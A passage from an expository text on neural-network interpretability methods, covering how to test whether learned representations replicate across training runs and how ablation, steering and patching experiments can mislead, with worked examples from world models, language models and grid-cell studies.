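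In a related test, Ye did train the recurrent weights. Two networks learned to indicate whether an action was under way. The network that generated its own actions reached 95.3% accuracy, and the matched control reached 91.9%. Ye then removed the training signal and ran both for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was 94.9% in the network with its own actions but fell to 53.9% in the control, close to chance. Ye concludes that a network maintains such a representation only if it is useful for prediction. But all the weights were frozen during those steps, so training can't explain the difference. The control's accuracy must have fallen because its inputs or internal activity changed, and the experiment doesn't show how.

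Matched noise would work badly for the cart, because random pushes would soon knock the pole over and the two networks would see very different images. The researcher could instead let a conventional controller balance the pole, using the true position, angle and speeds from the simulator, while the world model receives the images and pushes as usual. The pole would stay up, and the pushes would still move the cart and depend predictably on its motion, but none would come from the latent state. If the direction tracked these pushes just as closely, the policy's use of the state could not be causing the correlation. The world model would still receive the previous push as a direct input, so the researcher would also have to run an untrained network on the same episodes to measure how much correlation that input produces without training.

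## Repeating the finding across training runs

The four directions count as stable in the notebook because they looked the same early and late in the training of one network. Researchers also call a structure stable if it survives when the network learns a new task, or if it appears again in networks trained from other seeds. Each of these three findings rules out something different.

If the directions found at training step 50,000 match those at step 500,000, they are not a passing state of the weights. But both versions of the network come from the same random starting weights, and training may never have changed the weights that produce these directions. They would then match for the same reason that all directions match in a network that is never trained.

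A structure that persists across tasks is not specific to one behaviour. If the network learns to balance the pole and then to swing it up from below, directions that survive the change do not depend on one reward or one habit of pushing. They may have survived because the new task needs them, or only because learning it did not require changing them. The two tasks also share the cart, the camera and the carried-over weights, any of which could help explain why the directions survived.

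If a structure appears across training runs with different seeds, it is not an accident of one set of starting weights. It could still result from anything the runs share, including the architecture, the training objective, the kind of data and the researcher's method of analysis.

### Comparing subspaces within one network

Two versions of one network have the same units, so the researcher can compare their subspaces directly, using principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the angle between the closest pair at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on until there are $k$ angles. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the two subspaces. The cosines of the angles are then the singular values of $U^\top V$, and the mean squared cosine measures the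 overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2$$

The last expression is the sum of the squared entries of $U^\top V$, divided by $k$. An overlap of 1 means the subspaces are identical, even if the individual directions have rotated within them, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a state with $n$ units have an expected overlap of $k/n$, because a random direction of length one spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over $n$ perpendicular axes, and $k$ of those axes lie in the other subspace. For four directions among 256 units, this is 4/256, or about 0.016. The best-aligned pair of directions will be closer than this average suggests, with a cosine of about 0.2, so the researcher should report all the angles and not just the smallest.

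This baseline is usually too low, because activity in a trained network does not fill all 256 dimensions. Suppose nearly all of it lies in ten. Any two searches that favour directions with a lot of activity will pick from the same ten, and the expected overlap is closer to 4/10. An overlap of 0.6 between the early and late subspaces would be 38 times the first baseline but only 1.5 times the second. Repeating the search on both versions with the pushes swapped between episodes gives a better baseline, because it measures how much overlap the search produces when there is nothing to find.

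### Comparing subspaces across seeds

Directions found in networks trained from different seeds can't be compared directly, because unit 17 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 17 in another. Shuffling the 256 units of a trained network, and moving every weight along with its unit, would not change the predictions. But the overlap between the four directions before and after the shuffle would typically fall to about the level for random subspaces. Low overlap between seeds is therefore not evidence that the networks work differently.

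Researchers get round this by running both networks on the same recorded episodes and comparing the activity. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activity of the two networks, with one row per time step, one column per unit and the averages subtracted. Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings $YQ$ as close as possible to $X$. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is more flexible. It looks for a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no explicit alignment. It gives a single similarity index, which in its linear form is

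$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

and which is high if the time steps that look alike in one network also look alike in the other.

CKA gives most weight to directions with a lot of activity, and SVCCA, a common variant of CCA, first discards the directions with the least. Either method could miss a direction like Aadithiyan's surprise-tracking one, which lay almost at a right angle to the top 50 principal components.

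A flexible alignment can also find agreement where none exists. Suppose two sets of 256 units produce only unrelated noise and are recorded for 300 steps. After each unit's mean is subtracted, each set's activity spans 256 of the 299 available dimensions, so the two sets must share at least 256 + 256 − 299 = 213 dimensions, and CCA will find at least 213 perfect correlations. With 1,000 independent steps, perfect correlations are no longer guaranteed, but the average squared correlation is still 256/999, or about 0.26. Linear CKA is about 0.2 under the same conditions. Autocorrelation increases this false agreement, since 1,000 steps of a slowly moving cart may be equivalent to only 51 independent ones.

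*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this problem had affected the well-known claim that neural networks become more alike as they grow more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Larger networks have more units, which raises the similarity score for unrelated activity. They also have more layers, and because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, more layers mean more chances of a high score.

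Their correction starts by shuffling the rows of $Y$, so that each image's activity in one network is paired with some other caption's activity in the other. They recompute the score for, say, 200 shuffles and take the 95th percentile $\tau$ as the new zero point:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.45 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.27. If the reported figure is the best of many layer pairs, each shuffle must go through the same search for the best pair. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between the models' linear CKA scores and the ranking of the language models by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For a measure based only on which items are each other's nearest neighbours, it stayed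 near 0.85. The networks came to agree about which items are close together, but the evidence for a shared overall geometry mostly disappeared.

Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples need restricted shuffles, which for the cart means swapping whole episodes. The researcher can also measure agreement on held-out episodes, where an alignment that fitted only noise will do no better than chance.

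Neither correction deals with agreement that comes from the shared input. Two networks that receive images of the same cart will both have activity that follows the cart, whether or not they learned the same thing about it. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used SVCCA to compare trained and untrained recurrent networks that were given the same inputs. Some trained networks matched untrained ones better than they matched trained networks with a different activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its summed input. So a researcher also needs to measure how well a trained network aligns with an untrained one. Only agreement beyond that level suggests that networks trained from different seeds learned something in common.

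A correlation of 0.25 with the push in both networks does not show that the networks contain the same direction. If the two directions share nothing except the push, their correlation with each other will be only 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. The researcher has to compare the activity along the two directions, using episodes that were not used for the alignment.

### How many runs are enough

A long recording from one network gives a precise description of that network. To learn how often training produces the pattern, the researcher has to count training runs, and five seeds with 1,000 steps each are a sample of five. It helps to reduce each run to one number and to print all of them. Suppose five runs gave correlations of 0.41, 0.38, 0.02, 0.35 and −0.05. Their average is 0.22, close to the value in the notebook, but three of the networks have a fairly strong pattern and two have none. (Vakalis's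 identical training runs disagreed in this way near the point where a route first became detectable.)

If training produces the pattern with probability $p$, all $n$ runs will show it with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% lower bound on the success rate of $0.05^{1/n}$. The bound falls a good deal if even one run fails:

| Training runs | Lower bound if all succeed | Lower bound if one fails |
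|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Three successes in three runs do not rule out a procedure that fails more often than it works. Showing that the success rate is at least 95% takes 59 runs without a failure.

Some researchers accept a result if it appears in at least two of three training runs. A procedure that works in half of all runs would pass this rule half the time. The rule protects well against chance, since a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pass it in only 0.7% of cases, but it doesn't protect against a by-product of the architecture, which will pass every time.

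These figures assume that the researcher defined success beforehand and kept every run. The bounds no longer hold if the researcher can drop a seed that "didn't train properly" after looking at its directions. It is fair to exclude a run that failed to learn the task, provided that the researcher set the threshold in advance and reports how many runs missed it.

### A stable "self" in a robot's controller

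In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) reasoned that an agent's self is the most persistent part of its experience, so the part of its network that changes least as it learns new skills may represent that self.

The researchers mainly studied a simulated robot with four legs and eight powered joints. Its controller, a policy rather than a world model, had two hidden layers of 150 units each. The robot learned to walk, then to "wiggle" (turn on the spot), then to "bob" up and down, and went through this cycle up to 50 times. The researchers switched to the next behaviour when performance levelled off, and carried over only the policy's weights. They ran this procedure with ten seeds, and added eight control runs in which the robot practised a single behaviour throughout.

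The analysis had four steps:

1. Run the policies for different behaviours on one shared set of situations and record every hidden unit.
2. Link two units of a layer if the cosine similarity of their activity is at least 0.70, ignoring its sign, and treat each connected cluster as a group.
3. Match each unit in one policy with a unit in the next, using an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing.
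4. Score each unit's persistence by averaging two similarities, one between its activity and its partner's and one between their patterns of similarity to all other units.

The researchers called the largest group the "self" and pooled the other groups as the "task" part. At each change of behaviour, the task part changed more than the self, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The standard deviation across 916 changes was 3.1 points. In the robots that practised one behaviour, the first layer typically showed little or no gap, and the second layer showed a small one.

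The gap also appeared in a six-legged robot (six seeds) and in a robot arm that learned four sets of tasks (three seeds per set). The result held over a broad range of similarity thresholds. The researchers argue that units that keep working together while the behaviour changes cannot be encoding any single behaviour, so they probably help maintain a stable representation of the robot's own body.

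The paper reports a p-value of about $10^{-5956}$ for the gap, calculated as if all 916 changes were independent. The researchers acknowledge that they are not, because about 90 come from each run, and describe the figure as a measure of consistency. A more cautious calculation counts runs instead of changes. If all ten runs had a positive gap, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 1,024. That would still be good evidence that this kind of training reliably produces a gap.

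It is weaker evidence for the name. The definition selects the largest group, and size alone may raise the persistence score. In a large group of units with similar activity, a unit that loses its original partner can pair with a near-duplicate and still score well, whereas a unit in a small group has few substitutes. The single-behaviour robots don't rule this out, because their first layers had no equally clear large group to compare. A fairer control would keep the group sizes and the similarity within each group, but scramble what the units respond to from one behaviour to the next.

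A real gap could also have a more ordinary explanation. The robot's body, sensors and input format never changed. Any controller for such a robot has to detect whether the robot is tipping over and which feet are on the ground, and relearning this for each behaviour would be wasteful. Units that detect these things would therefore be shared across behaviours and persist. Their persistence can't show whether they represent the robot itself or just supply useful features for moving it.

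To test whether the group matters, the researchers froze the incoming weights of some units in the self group, or of the same number in the task part, while robots learned a new behaviour. In a separate test, they randomly reset the units' weights. Freezing the self group did less harm than freezing the task part, and resetting it did more. But the median differences on their measure were only 1.6% for freezing and 0.6% for resetting, and the direction held in 92.7% and 91.3% of resampled comparisons, short of the usual 95%. A rank-based comparison gave stronger support. These tests suggest that the group helps somewhat with learning new behaviours, but a set of general-purpose features would too. The paper leaves to future work the targeted ablations that would show whether particular groups are necessary or sufficient.

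"Persistent group" describes the finding better than "self" until someone tests whether the group represents the robot's body. One test would be to train robots with short and long legs, find how the group's activity differs between them, and then give a short-legged robot the activity typical of long legs. If the group represents the body, the robot should move as though its legs were longer.

### The same computation with different geometry

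Even if all ten robots have a persistent group, that group may work differently in each. Maheswaranathan and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out which features recur across networks. They trained recurrent networks on three tasks: remembering three separate bits, producing a wave at a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. They varied the architecture, the activation function, the number of units and the strength of a penalty on large weights, which gave 96 configurations. They trained each configuration with 30 seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

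SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, so the geometry of the activity depended heavily on choices that had nothing to do with the task. The researchers then looked at fixed points, states in which a network stays put, or very nearly, as long as its input does not change. In the memory task, a representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits, connected by unstable ones that channelled the activity from one memory to another. They turned these connections into a graph for each network, and the graphs were very similar across all the architectures. (They left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were less than 10% of the total, so the agreement is slightly overstated.)

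In the adding task, the simplest architecture stored the running total along a single direction. The more elaborate ones, which have gates that control what they remember, spread it over many directions, but all of them used essentially the same strategy. A researcher who required the same one-dimensional subspace in every network would have wrongly concluded that most of them used a different strategy.

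Part of this analysis needs no alignment at all. Near a fixed point $h^*$ with a constant input, the update of a recurrent network is approximately

$$h_t \approx h^* + J\,(h_{t-1}-h^*)$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how a small disturbance changes in one step. An eigenvalue of 0.9 means that a disturbance along a certain direction keeps 90% of its size at each step. The eigenvalues stay the same when the units are in a different order or when the whole state rotates. The researcher could therefore compare how long the effect of an extra push lasts in ten cart models without deciding which units correspond.

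### When the analysis has a seed of its own

A finding can depend on the world model's random seed and on the seed of the tool used to look for structure inside it, if the tool has one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the effect of the tool's seed. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a network's activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. They trained two on the same layer of the language model Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the random starting weights.

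Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features. Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one to maximize the pairs' overall similarity, once using the directions that detect each feature and once using the directions that rebuild the activity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, only 42% of features were shared, and the figure was 30% for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear, accurate descriptions, so being easy to interpret is a poor guide to whether a feature will reappear in another run.

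Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, explain much of this disagreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the others contained a close match. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, under a somewhat looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose's. The features that rarely recurred contributed little, since removing four times as many of them damaged the model's predictions less than removing features that nearly always recurred.

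As a set, however, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they were not simply noise. The runs divided that subspace up differently. The same could happen with the cart's four directions. Suppose one search returns four perpendicular directions and another returns four mixtures of them, each with a cosine of ±0.5 to every one of the originals. No individual direction passes a threshold of 0.7, although the two subspaces are identical and their overlap is exactly 1. A claim about the subspace therefore deserves more trust than a claim about one direction inside it.

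Autoencoders that perform similarly may not learn similar features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activity with ones trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). Training on five million tokens was enough for an autoencoder to rebuild the activity of the language model Gemma-2-2B nearly as well as the full version. But only 2% of the features strictly matched those of the full version, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. The researchers also point out that two matching procedures may agree on a feature's closest match even when the two features are not very similar.

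### Grid cells and the choices that every run shares

Retraining with different random seeds cannot reveal an artefact of a design choice that stays the same in every run. The dispute over grid cells, whose regular pattern of activity some position-tracking networks reproduce, was about this problem. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported that recurrent networks trained on path integration (tracking one's position from one's own movements) develop hexagonal grids if their activity cannot be negative. They also offered a mathematical explanation. If grids follow from the task, they are good evidence of what grid cells in the brain are for.

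In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration while varying the architecture, the training method and the form of the answer. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had grid-like units.

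Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. Networks that output coordinates, or activated output units with simple bump-shaped responses, did not develop grids. Grids appeared when each output unit's response had a central peak and a surrounding region of inhibition, and the width of that response determined the grid's spacing. With a closely related response, which earlier papers had described in their text but not used in their code, one run out of 1,086 produced a convincing grid. Two more runs with the same settings as that run but different seeds did not.

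A researcher using the favourable output could repeat the experiment from many seeds, find grids each time, and conclude that path integration produces them. That explanation would leave out the choice of output, on which the result depended. There is also evidence that grid-like behaviour can arise without training on path integration. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found it in networks without recurrence that had learned tasks unrelated to space.

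Sorscher and colleagues responded with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues tested the theory in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) and said the results called it into question. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), they maintained that networks almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration.

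A more recent review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), gives path integration a larger role. In the models it covers, the demand for an efficient code of position is enough to produce hexagonal grids, but their axes point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them, as in the brain. The review also notes that none of the trained networks has been shown to update its position by the mechanism proposed in earlier hand-built models. A referee objected that the review did not clearly separate two arguments. One starts from a known function of grid cells and uses a network to find the conditions that produce them. The other uses a network to learn what grid cells do, which requires choosing the conditions independently, because otherwise the result will only reflect what the researcher built in.

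The researcher with the cart is making the second kind of argument, and the wiring of the world model is one of the conditions. Random weights alone can produce the notebook's correlation of 0.25, so ten networks with that wiring could all show the pattern without any of them having learned it. Ten out of ten would put a lower bound of 0.74 on how often the pattern appears, but changing the seed ten more times would not show whether it was learned. The researcher would learn more by changing the recurrent design, or the way the push enters the state, while keeping predictions equally good. If the pattern appears with some wirings and not others, it is probably a by-product of the wiring. If the four directions look different in every design but an extra push affects each network's rollouts for the same number of steps, the networks may well share a function that has no fixed geometry.

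## How interventions can mislead

Changing the latent state while the model runs might show whether the cart's network uses the four directions, which more seeds cannot show. The result depends on what the researcher replaces the original activity with, what they measure afterwards, and which other edits they use for comparison. Published experiments have made mistakes in each of these choices.

### Ways to change a latent state

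Let $h$ be the latent state and $v$ a direction of length one, so that $h \cdot v$ is the activity along it. The most common interventions are variations on one piece of arithmetic:

$$\text{ablation:}\quad h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v + c\,v$$

$$\text{steering:}\quad h' = h + \alpha v$$

$$\text{patching:}\quad h' = h + \big((h_s - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Ablation replaces the activity along $v$ with a value $c$. In zero ablation $c$ is 0, in mean ablation it is the average activity over a recording, and in resampled ablation it is the activity from another moment chosen at random. Steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ to the existing activity. Patching copies the activity from a source state $h_s$, which the researcher picks because the explanation predicts a particular result. For example, copying the "action" activity from a moment after a left push should make the model predict as if the agent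 had pushed left.

Researchers can also use an optimiser to find the direction. In distributed alignment search, they write down a simple algorithm that might describe the network and choose one of the algorithm's variables, such as the last push. The optimiser then adjusts a subspace until patching it changes the network's output as changing the variable would change the algorithm's output.

The three kinds of ablation can have very different effects on the same network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places them on a single scale of doses, where +1 is the activity's ordinary value, −1 is its value in the opposite situation, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose activity along the cart's direction averages 3 after a right push and 1 after a left push. If three quarters of the pushes are to the right, the overall average is 2.5.

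| Intervention | New activity | Dose after a right push | Dose after a left push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean ablation | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resampled ablation | 3 (three times in four) or 1 | +1 or −1 | −1 or +1 |

Zero ablation here doubles the signal after a left push, and after a right push it substitutes an exaggerated left push. Mean ablation leaves half the signal after a right push. Only a value of 2 would remove the difference between the two situations, and none of the standard methods would use it, so it is worth trying several methods. Zhang did this with IRIS, which represents each frame of a game as a four-by-four grid of tokens. Replacing one token at a time with zeros, an average or a random token gave nearly the same ranking of the tokens by importance (rank correlations of at least 0.93).

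Ablation tests whether a structure is necessary for a capacity, meaning that the network loses the capacity without it. Patching tests whether the structure is sufficient, meaning that setting it while leaving the rest of the state unchanged produces the predicted effect. An intervention is selective if it has a larger effect than similar interventions elsewhere and its effects are mostly those the explanation predicts. Cutting a robot's power would show that power is necessary for balancing, but the intervention would not be selective, because it would stop everything else too.

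### Scoring an edit with the probe that defined it

To find the "confusion" direction, Aadithiyan trained a probe to tell from the small Dreamer's recurrent state whether the model's surprise was above the median. Removing this direction from 600 held-out states lowered the probe's score by 0.586, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing each of 50 random directions changed the score by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.026. The change from removing the confusion direction was therefore about 22 standard deviations below the random average, and Aadithiyan calls the direction "causally load-bearing".

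The paper doesn't state exactly how it obtained the direction it edited, but the probe's own weights are the only source its method suggests. If that is where the direction came from, the result follows from algebra. Before conversion to a probability, a linear probe's score is $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The edited direction is $v = w/\lVert w\rVert$, so after the ablation the score is

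$$w\cdot h - (h\cdot v)(w\cdot v) + b = w\cdot h - w\cdot h + b = b$$

Every state now gets the same score, regardless of how high the model's surprise had been. This would happen even if the rest of the network did not use the direction.

The random directions don't help, because they hardly overlap with the probe. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and $w$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 1/16. If all the edits move the state by the same distance, the random ones will change the unconverted score by about a sixteenth as much as the edit along $v$, which gives a z of about −16. A probe trained to predict coin flips would get the same result. The exact z depends on the conversion to a probability and on how far each edit moves the state, and it ranged from −3.9 to −8.0 across five separately trained models. But we should expect a large z whether or not the network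 uses the direction.

Aadithiyan also replaced each state's activity along the direction $v$ with that of a real state at the opposite level of confusion, which changed the score by −0.761. This avoids artificial values but is circular in the same way, because the activity along $v$ determines the probe's score. Copying that activity from another state therefore copies that state's score.

Three other measurements could have been less circular. The first was persistence, measured by letting the model run on after the edit and scoring its later states with the probe. The effect was still 81% of its original size after one step, 60% after five and 50% after ten. This involves the network's own computation, and it was not inevitable, since most of the change that Chen and Liu made in their world model had left the edited directions within one step. But Dreamer's recurrent state is a gated mixture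 of the previous state and new content, so an edit along almost any direction may partly survive. To show that confusion persists unusually well, the researcher would have to edit along each random direction and measure how much of the change remained along that same direction. The paper's comparison instead measured how much the random edits changed the confusion score, and that change was small from the start.

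The second measurement was whether the agent continued a rollout or took a real observation. The edit flipped this decision in 82% of cases, compared with 25% for random directions, and the effect was clear in three of five trained models. However, the agent makes this decision using a rule that Aadithiyan added, which compares the probe's score with a threshold. The measurement is therefore circular, like the first, and neither the three models in which it succeeded nor the two in which it failed are evidence about whether the network uses the direction.

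Prediction error was the only one of the three measures that didn't depend on the probe. Removing the direction did not clearly change the error in the next predicted observation in any of the five models. In the main model, removing it also had no more effect than removing a random direction on how far rollouts drifted from what really happened. Aadithiyan accepts that the direction does not drive short-term accuracy. The remaining evidence is that the state contains a decodable, fairly lasting record of recent surprise.

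The network might still use this record for something else. For instance, a model that had recently predicted poorly might spread its next predictions over more possibilities without making them better or worse on average. Measuring that spread before and after the edit would be a fair test, because the measurement doesn't use the probe.

### Larger shifts and larger changes

Zhang avoided this circularity by measuring the network's own predictions. Zhang steered the fifth layer of IRIS along the directions of probes for the ball and paddle in Breakout, then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Larger shifts along these directions produced larger changes, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle's position.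 Zhang took this to confirm that the network uses these representations.

Nearly any direction could have given that correlation. With no shift, the divergence is zero, and it cannot be negative, so it can only go up from there. For a small shift of size $\alpha$ it is approximately

$$D(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,\alpha^2$$

where $k$ measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. The sensitivity affects the height of the curve but not its shape, and correlation ignores height. If the shifts are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is about 0.97. A direction with a thousandth of the sensitivity would get the same score, provided that its effect was large enough to measure.

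Zhang ran controls for the probes' accuracy, using a random model, shuffled labels and raw pixels, but ran none for the shifts, such as shifts of equal length along random directions. The shift results also come from one layer of one model playing one game. Zhang probed a second world model, DIAMOND, which generates each frame by gradually removing noise, but reported no interventions on it.

The size of the changes is more informative. At the same shift of 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Since divergence grows with the square of the shift, this sixteenfold difference means the output was about four times as sensitive to the paddle direction. This compares the two directions with each other, but it doesn't show whether either is unusual. If random directions also gave 0.002, the ball direction would be no more important than a random one.

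Even a large divergence would show that the predictions had changed, but not that the predicted ball had moved. To test for movement, a researcher could turn the predicted tokens back into an image and check whether steering towards the right moves the ball right by about the expected distance and leaves the paddle in place.

### Dormant pathways

An edit can pass such a test and still work through a route that the intact network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. The hidden state is the input $x$ times (1, 0, 1), and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units with weights (0, 2, 1). An input of $x$ gives the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and an output of $0 \times x + 2 \times 0 + 1 \times x = x$. The network copies its input, and only the third unit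 appears to carry it to the output. The first unit is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because its activity is always zero.

Now take the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and patch along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

1. The two hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their difference is (4, 0, 4).
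2. The part of this difference that lies along $v$ is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the original state gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output is exactly what the network would have produced for an input of 5, even though the third unit still holds a 1. The patch combined the first unit's information about the input with the second unit's connection to the output. An alignment search that scored candidates only by the output would not rank the third unit above this direction.

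Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". To do so, it represents, among other things, which name came first. They used alignment search to look for this information in one layer where earlier work had found little sign of it, and in the residual stream, the main channel that connects the layers. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means that no preference remained on average.

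| What they patched | Inside the layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activity | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Inside the layer, intervening on a single direction had a large effect, while intervening on the whole layer had almost none. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of the single direction's effect. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference, so Makelov and colleagues regard the direction there as faithful.

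Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same check to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agreed was faithful. Part of that unit's direction is also disconnected, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this part and patched along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output was 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect survived, so the check would wrongly reject the third unit.

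The figure of 20% depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we first rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because a network with a single output leaves the same remainder, apart from its length, for every direction that affects the output. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. Either way, the toy network is too small for this check to tell the two apart. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions. In a real network, a claim that a pathway is dormant needs evidence about particular layers and connections.

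Wu and colleagues objected more strongly to the experiments on real models. Intervening on the direction inside GPT-2's layer reduced the model's preference by 47% but flipped its answer in only 4% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without being able to flip the answer alone. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov's team had fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues pointed out that such a direction may only produce the answer it was trained on, and argued that learned directions should always be tested on examples left out of their training.

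Whether the GPT-2 direction is an illusion depends partly on its intended use. A dormant route might be enough for an engineer who only wants to change the model's answer. But the direction's effect is poor evidence about how the intact model works, because patching the entire layer did not shift the answer the same way.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn that comparison into a general check. They prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the toy network, the sum is exact. Patching along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and patching the third unit raises it by 4, for a total of 4. Patching a part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite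 direction.

Alignment search tends to find parts of a model where an intervention changes the output more than replacing the whole input does, if its training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. In one small language model, intervening on a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by training the search to match the effect of replacing the whole input rather than to maximise the effect of the intervention.

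In the cart example, the researcher should first patch the complete latent state from a left-push moment into a right-push moment. If patching only the four directions changes the predictions three times as much as patching the complete state, the extra change is not evidence that those directions encode the push especially well.

### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

Every method so far looks for straight directions. A researcher could instead translate the state through a flexible function, patch the translated version and translate it back. But the theorem by Sutter and colleagues, discussed earlier, shows that with this much freedom, a successful patch is almost no evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm. If every input leaves a distinct state, a flexible enough function can in effect recover the input from the state, carry out the algorithm itself, and select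 a replacement state that leads to the required output. The patch can then succeed even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They used the same name-completion task and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. Their flexible translations were neural networks fitted to Pythia language models of several sizes. On Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, patches through these translations produced the output the algorithm would give up to 100% of the time. In a simpler task, checking whether pairs of inputs were equal, patches did so over 80% of the time on a random network.

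Restricting the translation to rotations and reflections, which are linear, restored some of the contrast. Pythia-410M began to learn the name task at about training step 3,000. The most flexible translation scored almost perfectly before and throughout training, while the linear translation's score roughly followed the model's progress. In the equality task, linear translations worked less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but flexible translations worked equally well in all of them. The linear method could therefore give some indication of when and where the network represented a variable.

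A researcher who allows any method could find almost anything, but allowing only linear methods does not fully solve the problem. Sutter and colleagues found that linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the translations had also learned part of the task. The dormant direction in GPT-2 was linear too. Linear methods can also miss information that isn't encoded linearly. In one of the later stages of DIAMOND, Zhang's linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an $R^2$ of −0.27, worse than guessing the average, while a small neural network reached 0.91. A researcher using only linear methods would have missed the ball there.

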